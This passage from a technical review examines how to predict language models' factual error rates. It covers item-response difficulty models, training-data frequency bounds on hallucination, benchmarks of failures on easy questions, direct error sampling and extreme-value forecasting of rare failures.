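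Popularity also has to be measured in the question's language. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) matched facts to text in 316 language editions of Wikipedia. The five editions that contributed the most matches held 63.4% of the total, and the 200 that contributed the fewest held 2.7%. These figures suggest why English page views would be a poor guide to how hard the same question is in Swahili, although they measure the amount of text rather than models' errors. The large differences in difficulty between translated versions of MMLU questions also suggest this.

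### Where page views mislead

Page views measure how often people read about a subject, not how often it appears in a model's training text. *LMEnt* (2025) counted the training passages that mention both the subject of a PopQA question and its answer. This count tracked model performance better than page views did. Outside testers usually can't calculate it for closed models, though the developers could.

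Even a count of documents can mislead if different subjects share a name. Li found that models recognised 44.6% of computer scientists with uniquely spelled names but only 22.6% of those with common East Asian surnames, after controlling for citations.

Models can sometimes work out a rare fact they haven't learned, for example by inferring a village's country from its name. In Calderon and colleagues' data, thinking led models to answer correctly on 5–20% of the facts that they had failed to reproduce from the original text, though the models may have learned some of these facts without the test detecting it. Popular subjects can be unexpectedly hard because a common misconception about them may appear in more documents than the truth. The error term has to cover both cases, and a tester who knows of a misconception could add it as a feature.

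The effect of popularity also varies between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided subjects into three groups by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a public database of facts. From the least to the most popular group, GPT-5.4's recall, the share of the expected facts it produced, rose from 24.2% to 38.7%, while Llama 4 Scout's rose from 7.5% to 8.1%. If popularity had made the facts easier by the same amount for both models, Llama 4 Scout would have reached about 14%. A single difficulty for each question therefore can't describe both models well, and letting the weight on popularity differ between models would fit the results better.

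Finally, the questions a model is most likely to get confidently wrong may not be the ones it is least likely to get right. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested five families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence peaked for PopQA subjects with between 10 and 10,000 monthly page views, not for the most obscure ones. A tester studying false statements should therefore predict wrong answers separately and allow for a peak in the middle of the popularity range.

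### Difficulty from the question's text

A tester can use software to extract features from a question's wording instead of choosing them by hand. Truong and colleagues call their method amortized calibration. They pass each question through Llama-3-8B, which turns it into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text. The predicted difficulty is a weighted sum of these numbers. They choose the weights that best explain the right and wrong answers of all the language models, so they never estimate a separate difficulty for each question. They can then predict a new question's difficulty from its embedding alone.

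Truong and colleagues compared amortized calibration with ordinary calibration on 22 datasets. One of their measures was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ordinary calibration had an average AUC of 0.83 on answers left out of the fit, and amortized calibration nearly matched it across the datasets. The two methods' ability estimates were also about equally good.

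This is encouraging, but a similar AUC doesn't show how far an individual question's predicted difficulty is from its fitted difficulty. Truong and colleagues report average errors of 0.12 and 0.15 for a program that writes questions to a requested difficulty. These errors are the average gap between the requested difficulty and the difficulty that the predictor assigned to the new question, so they don't measure how hard the question is for real models.

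Like Fischer's model, amortized calibration has no error term, so its predictions come without intervals. A tester can estimate τ by holding out some calibrated questions and comparing their predicted and fitted difficulties. The questions have to be held out because a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers can usually reproduce the difficulties of a benchmark with fewer questions than that exactly, even if those difficulties are random. The 22 datasets mix mathematics, law, safety and other subjects, so the results don't show how well the method predicts the difficulty of recalling facts.

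Gor and colleagues applied the CAIMIRA method to quiz questions, which are closer to factual recall. CAIMIRA also calculates difficulty from an embedding, but separately for each of its five skills. It doesn't fit any difficulties freely, so checking its predictions would require a separate fit to compare them with. That check should hold out whole quiz questions, because items made from the same question share most of their clues.

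In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted a Rasch model to 35 language models' answers to 2,000 mathematics problems. They then trained a network to judge which of two problems was harder, because they expected numerical predictions of difficulty to be unreliable. They used the network's judgements to train another model to rewrite competition problems. Scores fell by an average of 21.73% on the rewritten problems, which suggests that the judgements were at least roughly right. A ranking is enough for making problems harder, but calculating a model's chance of answering a new one correctly requires a numerical estimate of difficulty.

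Embeddings also don't show why a question is hard. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* describes a method in which a language model proposes explanations in words. The method tests each explanation on held-out items, then keeps the set that best predicts difficulty.

### Rating what a question demands

Another approach is to rate each question against written descriptions of what it requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 such rubrics, each with levels from 0 to 5 or more. Five cover areas of knowledge, 11 cover abilities such as logical and quantitative reasoning, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. A separate score records how hard the answer is to guess. A puzzle about someone's false belief might get level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

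A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. For each of 15 language models, the researchers then plotted the success rate against the level of each demand and used the curves to estimate 18 abilities. The levels come from fixed descriptions, so adding stronger models doesn't move the scale the way it does in ordinary IRT.

For each language model, the researchers trained a separate program to predict success on a new question from the question's demand levels. These programs predicted success better than ones based on embeddings or fine-tuning, and their advantage was largest on new tasks and new benchmarks. This is better evidence that the method works on unfamiliar questions than a test on more questions from the same benchmark would be. But the tasks mixed reasoning with knowledge, so good overall predictions could come mainly from the reasoning questions.

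The knowledge ratings may also miss how rare a fact is. The year a village was founded takes no specialist training to understand, but a model may never have learned it. Page views would help identify obscure facts like this, and the rubrics would help identify widely documented facts that require expert knowledge. A tester could use both page views and rubric ratings as features in the same explanatory IRT model and check whether τ falls.

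### Difficulty for people and for models

Asking people to rate how hard new questions are would be simple, but it only helps if the questions people find hard are also hard for language models. Few direct comparisons exist for factual recall. The closest evidence comes from Gor and colleagues, who studied quiz questions with clues that run from hard to easy for people. People did relatively well on indirect clues, while large language models did relatively well on specific details. Human ratings would therefore probably overstate how hard detailed facts are for models and understate how hard indirect wording is. However, Gor and colleagues measured people's answers, and people's ratings of difficulty could differ from how well they answer.

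In mathematics, Li, Xu and colleagues state that their fitted difficulty measures how hard a problem is for models, not for people. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models could solve very hard college problems yet fail at some basic arithmetic. Neither point shows how well human ratings would predict the difficulty of factual questions, which depends more on what the training text contains. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues also compared their automatic ratings with human ones, but that tests whether raters agree about what a question demands, not whether the question is hard for models.

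Language models may also be bad at judging how obscure a fact is. When Li asked GPT-5 to write factual questions at set levels of obscurity, about 82% fell into the two easiest of seven levels, whatever level he requested. He took most of the harder questions from databases instead.

A tester can ask several people to rate the difficulty of 100 calibrated factual questions, then correlate their average ratings with the fitted difficulties. The correlation would have a standard error of at most about 0.1. The tester can then add the ratings to a regression that already includes page views and the kind of fact, to see whether they lower τ enough to be worth collecting.

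## Predicting error rates on rare facts and rare failures

Testers can predict how often a model will be wrong on questions that no benchmark contains by combining an estimate of the model's ability with predictions of how hard those questions are. The predicted error rates need to be accurate both for obscure facts, which models usually get wrong but people seldom ask about, and for easy questions, which people ask so often that even a tiny failure rate produces many false answers.

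### From difficulty to an error rate

The error rate in a particular use is the chance of a wrong answer at each level of difficulty, averaged over the questions people ask:

error rate = ∫ P(wrong | θ, b) f(b) db

Here f(b) is the question mix, expressed as the share of questions at each difficulty b. If the questions fall into a few groups, the integral is just a weighted sum. Take a model with an ability of 3 that never abstains, and suppose that the Rasch model holds:

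| Questions | Share of use | Difficulty | Chance of an error | Contribution to the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | −2 | 0.67% | 0.60 points |
| Medium | 9% | 1 | 11.9% | 1.07 points |
| Rare facts | 1% | 5 | 88.1% | 0.88 points |

The total error rate is about 2.6%. Questions on rare facts make up 1% of the workload but account for about a third of the errors, more than the easy questions do. A random sample of 1,000 questions would contain only about ten on rare facts.

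The formula counts wrong answers, so it must also include the model's guessing rate at each difficulty. If the model abstained on 80% of the rare facts it didn't know, and on nothing else, the total would drop to 1.9% even though the model knew no more than before.

### How much the curve matters

The easy group's 0.67% comes from a part of the logistic curve where benchmarks provide hardly any data. Lord's older normal curve, rescaled to match the logistic one as closely as possible, is a natural comparison. When the model's ability is two units above a question's difficulty, the logistic curve gives an error rate of 11.9% and the normal curve 12.0%. At five units, the rates are 0.67% and 0.17%. That gap is only half a percentage point, so both curves would fit ordinary benchmark data about equally well, but the logistic curve predicts four times as many errors on questions this easy.

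Under either curve, the expected number of errors on 100 easy questions is less than one. There is no theoretical reason to prefer one curve over the other for questions this easy.

A ceiling of 99% correct would instead raise the error rate on easy questions to 1.66%. The table changes one assumption of the example in each row:

| Change | Error rate, easy questions | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|
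| None | 0.67% | 2.6% |
| Scaled normal curve | 0.17% | 2.1% |
| Ceiling of 99% on all questions | 1.66% | 3.5% |
| Easy questions have a discrimination of 0.8 | 1.80% | 3.6% |
| Ability is 2.7 instead of 3 | 0.90% | 3.1% |
| Rare facts are 2% of use, easy questions 89% | 0.67% | 3.4% |

None of these changes would stand out in a normal benchmark report. An error of 0.3 in ability is typical of a short adaptive test, and a benchmark with 1% of its answer keys wrong looks just like one with a ceiling of 99%. The total is somewhat less sensitive than the easy group because the choice of curve barely affects the medium and rare questions. For a workload of only easy questions, the prediction could be anywhere from 0.17% to 1.8%, too wide a range to be much use.

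### An unknown question mix

The last row of the table shows the effect of the workload. If rare facts made up 5% of the questions instead of 1%, with the extra ones replacing easy questions, the total error rate would be 6.1%. A careful estimate of the model's ability is therefore little help in predicting its error rate for someone who has only a vague idea of what people will ask.

Companies that run chatbots can see their users' questions, but outside testers usually can't. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers build test sets from past use or a small trial release. It also warns that past questions may stop being representative, because people start using models in new settings as they improve.

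Estimating the mix takes less work than measuring errors because the tester doesn't need reference answers. They only need to sample real questions at random and predict each one's difficulty from features such as page views. With 1,000 sampled questions, the estimate of a true 1% share has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, which makes the example's total error rate uncertain by a little under 0.3 points.

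The tester should keep the whole spread of difficulties, not only the group averages. If the easy questions' difficulties average −2 with a standard deviation of 1, their average error rate is 1.1%, instead of the 0.67% predicted from the average difficulty alone.

### Facts that appear once in the training data

Researchers can also predict errors on rare facts from the training data instead of from answers to a benchmark. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on the error rate of a base model, which is a model trained to predict text but not yet trained to follow instructions or admit uncertainty. The limit depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training data.

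The proof relies on an estimator that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose we collect 1,000 statements of people's birthdays at random, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 don't mention that person. The removed statement is a random draw like any other, so the chance that the next new statement is about someone missing from the collection is also about 20%. The share of statements about people who appear only once therefore estimates this chance, which statisticians call the missing mass.

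The estimate of the missing mass is accurate when there is a lot of data. Under the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use, there is a 99% probability that the estimate is within 6 percentage points of the true value for 10,000 statements, and within 0.6 points for a million.

A model can't have learned a birthday that its training data never mention, and there is no pattern from which to work it out. If the model still states birthdays as often as its training text does, it has to invent some of them. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect that if 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model will be wrong on at least 20% of them. Their theorem adds some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

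error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration.

The term with N has a large effect on the limit. For s = 20% and δ = 0, the limit is 18.0% with 100 million examples and 7.7% with a million. With 10,000 examples, the correction is about 90 percentage points, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

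To prove the theorem, Kalai and colleagues treat the model as a classifier. They take a set of answers, half of them right and half randomly chosen wrong ones, and count the model as accepting an answer if it gives that answer a probability above 1/E. When a fact is missing from the training data, the right answer is unrelated to anything the model has learned, so the classifier is right only half the time on average. They then show that a base model's error rate when generating answers is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier. Twice a half is one, so the whole missing mass becomes errors, apart from the corrections.

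The limit can't be raised much. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated procedure whose error rate is at most s plus a small correction. It memorises every fact in the training data and guesses at random on the others, abstaining at the rate found in the training data.

This result points to a weakness in using the Rasch curve for very rare facts. In the example, raising the model's ability from 3 to 5 would cut its errors on the rarest questions from 88% to 50%. But if a birthday isn't in the training data, every model without a search tool has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, regardless of ability, so the curve for that question is flat. A Rasch fit would give the question a very high difficulty and still predict that stronger models will eventually answer it.

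### When the limit applies

The theorem assumes that the right answers are random and independent of one another. Birthdays nearly meet this assumption, but models can sometimes work out other rare facts, or at least guess a museum's opening year to within a few decades. The theorem also assumes that the training data contain no errors and that there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect models to make more errors when these two assumptions fail.

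The theorem also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher without it. But if people mostly ask about well-documented subjects, they will see fewer errors than the share of once-mentioned facts suggests, so the theorem can't replace the question mix in the error-rate formula.

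The most important condition is calibration. The δ in the theorem compares how often the model produces answers to which it gives a probability above 1/E with how often the training data contain such answers. Ordinary training on text pushes δ towards zero, because if δ were large, the model could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down. Later training can make δ so large that the limit disappears.

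Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain. Their example is a system that answers questions using a database of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated in the theorem's sense.

When a chatbot can abstain, the missing mass limits how many questions it can answer correctly but doesn't set a minimum for wrong answers. If 20% of the questions concern arbitrary facts that weren't in its training data, it can't answer much more than 80% correctly without a search tool. The number of false answers it gives to the other 20% depends on how often it guesses.

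Kalai and Vempala's original version, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), covered models that produce statements without a prompt and never abstain. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, used the same setting to ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They found that hallucination depends on innovation, the probability that the model produces a statement that isn't in its training data. Suppose 10% of a model's statements are new, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and one in 1,000 of them is. On average, 9.99% of the model's statements are then false, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data won't remove these errors if the model continues to produce new statements.

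Das and Srivastava's result depends on the strong assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that works out someone's age from two dates also produces an unseen statement, but that statement is probably true. The result is therefore convincing for birthdays and similar facts, but not for facts that a model can derive.

### Simulations with controlled training data

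Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They started with bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. They trained each model on 10,000 such facts and then had it generate 10,000 of its own.

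As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The final rate is consistent with the theory, even though it is only half the share of once-seen facts, because the theory's lower limit on hallucination subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some of the training examples. Repeating as little as 5% of them cut hallucinations by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. When they fine-tuned language models on short biographies, the method also significantly reduced hallucinations in six of the eight configurations they tried.

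The experiments support the direction of the effect but don't provide a formula for predicting error rates. Miao and Kearns report that the exact coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its size and the data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that one can estimate hallucination rates from simple counts from the training data if a model is sufficiently well calibrated. But even where such counts are available, released models have had later training that the theory leaves out.

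### Failures on easy questions

Counts of training documents don't help predict errors on easy questions, where a model has the information or skill it needs and still sometimes fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured such failures on tasks that most people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, or naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

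The benchmark has 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four closely related prompts. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and measured how often a single attempt succeeded and how often a model succeeded consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but when every attempt had to succeed, they passed an average of 85.8% of the families (range 80.5% to 92.4%). The lowest score on this stricter measure was 18.6%, from a model that succeeded on at least one attempt in nearly every family.

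Repetition alone can produce a drop like that of the best models. If each attempt independently has a 97% chance of success, four attempts in a row all succeed 88.5% of the time. A model that always failed the same 3% of prompts would score 97% on both single attempts and sets of four. A response matrix with one run per question can't distinguish these two models, and an upper asymptote fitted to it would be the same for both. Users would notice the difference, since asking again can expose a random failure but not a fixed one.

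Kelly and colleagues kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. A prompt that every model has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt has an 18% chance of being kept, and this rises to 88% if the chance of failure is 10%. The benchmark's error rate is therefore higher than the rate on easy questions in general, and putting it into the formula for everyday questions would overstate the errors.

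Humanity's First Exam is also not a test of factual recall. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and many of the text tasks involve following rules or doing simple arithmetic. The benchmark therefore doesn't show where the ceiling is for factual questions, such as those about capital cities. But it is good evidence that even the best models occasionally fail on tasks well within their ability, so it isn't safe to assume a curve that climbs to 100%.

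### Answers that change from day to day

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a study by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examines how consistently leading chatbots answer factual questions. Full Fact's staff asked the chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They then checked the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

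Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. The most common problems were outdated information and rules for one part of the UK that chatbots presented as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact found clearly inconsistent answers in only a handful of cases. In one of them, a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

A one-day benchmark would miss many such failures. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on 5% of days, a one-day test has a 95% chance of missing the error, while a 70-day test has a 3% chance of missing it. But repeating the same 22 questions gives a good estimate of the error rate on those questions and little information about the error rate on the thousands of others that people ask.

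The reason a chatbot's answers change also matters. In a separate trial on false claims circulating online, Full Fact identified 39 major chatbot errors in five months. Most of the models it asked labelled an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window as real. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others still gave wrong ones.

When a chatbot cites a new article, it has information it lacked before, so the question has become easier and its difficulty estimate is out of date. Answers also vary at random. For chatbots that search the web, a tester should therefore ask each question many times on the same day to measure the random variation, and repeat the whole test later to see whether the difficulties have shifted.

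### Counting errors directly

The simplest alternative to a fitted curve is to ask a random sample of real questions and count the wrong answers. This works even if the sample contains no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n answers in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

If a model gives 300 answers without an error, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. Saying with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 answers without an error. If one of n answers is wrong, the upper limit on the error rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

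Direct sampling can settle which of the two curves better predicts the error rate. In the example, about 450 easy questions without an error would rule out the logistic curve's 0.67%, and about 1,800 would rule out the normal curve's 0.17%. The tester has to check every apparent error by hand, because one wrong answer key can change the result, but this is quick with so few errors.

The sample must consist of separate questions. Twenty-two questions asked on each of 70 days would give 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but treating them as independent trials would make the limit far too low.

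Item response theory can reduce the number of questions that direct sampling needs, but the error rates still come from the sample. Suppose the tester knows the shares of easy, medium and rare questions in the earlier example. With a plain random sample of 1,000 questions, the estimate of the total error rate has a standard error of 0.50 percentage points. The tester could instead draw about 690 easy questions, 280 medium ones and 30 on rare facts, and weight the three error rates by the groups' shares of real use. This reduces the standard error to 0.33 points. A plain random sample would need about 2,200 questions to reach the same precision.

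Most of the sample should still be easy questions, because they make up 90% of use and a small mistake about their error rate has a large effect on the overall estimate. The difficulty estimates only sort the questions into groups, so errors in them make the result less precise but don't bias it, as long as the tester samples at random within each group and knows each group's share of use.

### Extrapolating from the worst questions

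Direct sampling becomes impractical for very rare failures. A test set has hundreds or thousands of questions, while widely used models answer billions a day. Jones and colleagues try to predict failures at that scale from the worst results in a small test.

They start by measuring how likely each question is to produce an unwanted response, which they call its elicitation probability p. A question that looks safe after one answer may have a p of 0.1%, which repeated sampling or the model's own output probabilities can reveal. They convert each p into a score,

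ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and take the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. Jones and colleagues fit that line and extend it.

Suppose the worst question in 100 has a p of 0.034% and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 1.8%, so −ln p is about 8 and 4. A straight line in ψ means that −ln p halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, to 2 for the worst question in 10,000 and 1 for the worst in 100,000. The predicted probabilities are 13.5% and 37%, so a behaviour that almost never appears in the test would be common for at least one question in a large deployment.

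Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among as many as 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. They underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal curve fitted to all the queries.

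The gap was much wider for predictions of how many queries would exceed a fixed probability. The typical error was a factor of about 6 or 7 for the extreme-value method and more than 2,000 for the log-normal curve. A curve fitted mainly to ordinary queries can be badly wrong about extreme ones, and the Rasch curve has the same problem with easy questions. Fitting only the extreme values reduces this problem, but the result depends on just ten queries and can change with the test set.

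The models in these experiments are now old, and Jones and colleagues didn't study factual errors. Their method has little to offer for rare facts, because even a small test will contain questions that the model gets wrong every time, so the highest failure rate is already known. The method is better suited to easy questions, each with a small chance of failure, when a tester wants to know whether some fail far more often than the rest.

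The method also estimates the chance of at least one failure across many questions, which is different from an average error rate. If 100,000 questions each have a 0.001% chance of a dangerous response, there is a 63% chance of at least one. For instructions that could cause a disaster, the chance of even one failure is what matters. For wrong dates and names, the average is usually more useful, and an estimate that is off by a factor of 6 would be too imprecise to distinguish an error rate of 0.17% from one of 0.67%.

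Like the error-rate formula, the extreme-value method assumes that test questions and deployment questions come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't test the method when the two distributions differ, and their largest deployment was about 1,000 times the size of the test.

### Checking predictions outside the calibrated range

Predictions for very easy or very hard questions need to be tested on such questions. Experiments on new tasks are a related but different test. Krumdick and colleagues distinguish interpolation, which predicts a language model's answers to new questions from tasks it has already attempted, from extrapolation, which predicts its answers on tasks it hasn't. The type of item response model mattered much less in interpolation than in extrapolation. Extrapolation usually improved when the same number of observed answers came from more tasks, especially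 with a multidimensional model.

This is a good reason to estimate ability from varied questions. But Krumdick and colleagues divided the tasks at random rather than by difficulty, so both sets probably contained easy and hard questions. Their average errors over whole tasks were also far too large to distinguish an error rate of 0.67% on easy questions from one of 1.66%.

Zhou and colleagues object that average scores give no information about single questions. DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, for example, doesn't show how much more likely it is to solve an easy problem than a very hard one. Using their rubrics, they found that a model's level on the knowledge scales depended mostly on its size, while training it to reason step by step mainly raised other abilities, such as logical and quantitative reasoning. A tester could therefore underestimate a small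 reasoning model's error rate on rare facts by predicting it from the model's success in mathematics.

Anyone with a large response matrix for factual questions could test the curve directly. They would estimate the questions' difficulties from one group of models, then estimate a second group's abilities using only questions of medium difficulty. They would then use the fitted curve to predict the second group's answers to the easiest and hardest questions, and compare these predictions with the actual answers.

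Suppose the second group has 40 models and each answers 500 questions that are five units below its ability. The logistic curve predicts about 134 wrong answers out of 20,000, the scaled normal curve about 33, and a logistic curve with a 99% ceiling about 333. These predictions are far enough apart that the actual count would show which curve comes closest, even allowing for related models and a few missed errors in the answer keys.

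On the hardest questions, a few lucky guesses could account for most of the correct answers, so the tester would need a different comparison. The tester could group the models by ability and check whether the stronger groups do better on these questions by as much as the curve predicts. If they don't, the facts may be missing from the models' training data, and a higher ability estimate would then not be a reason to expect fewer errors on these questions.
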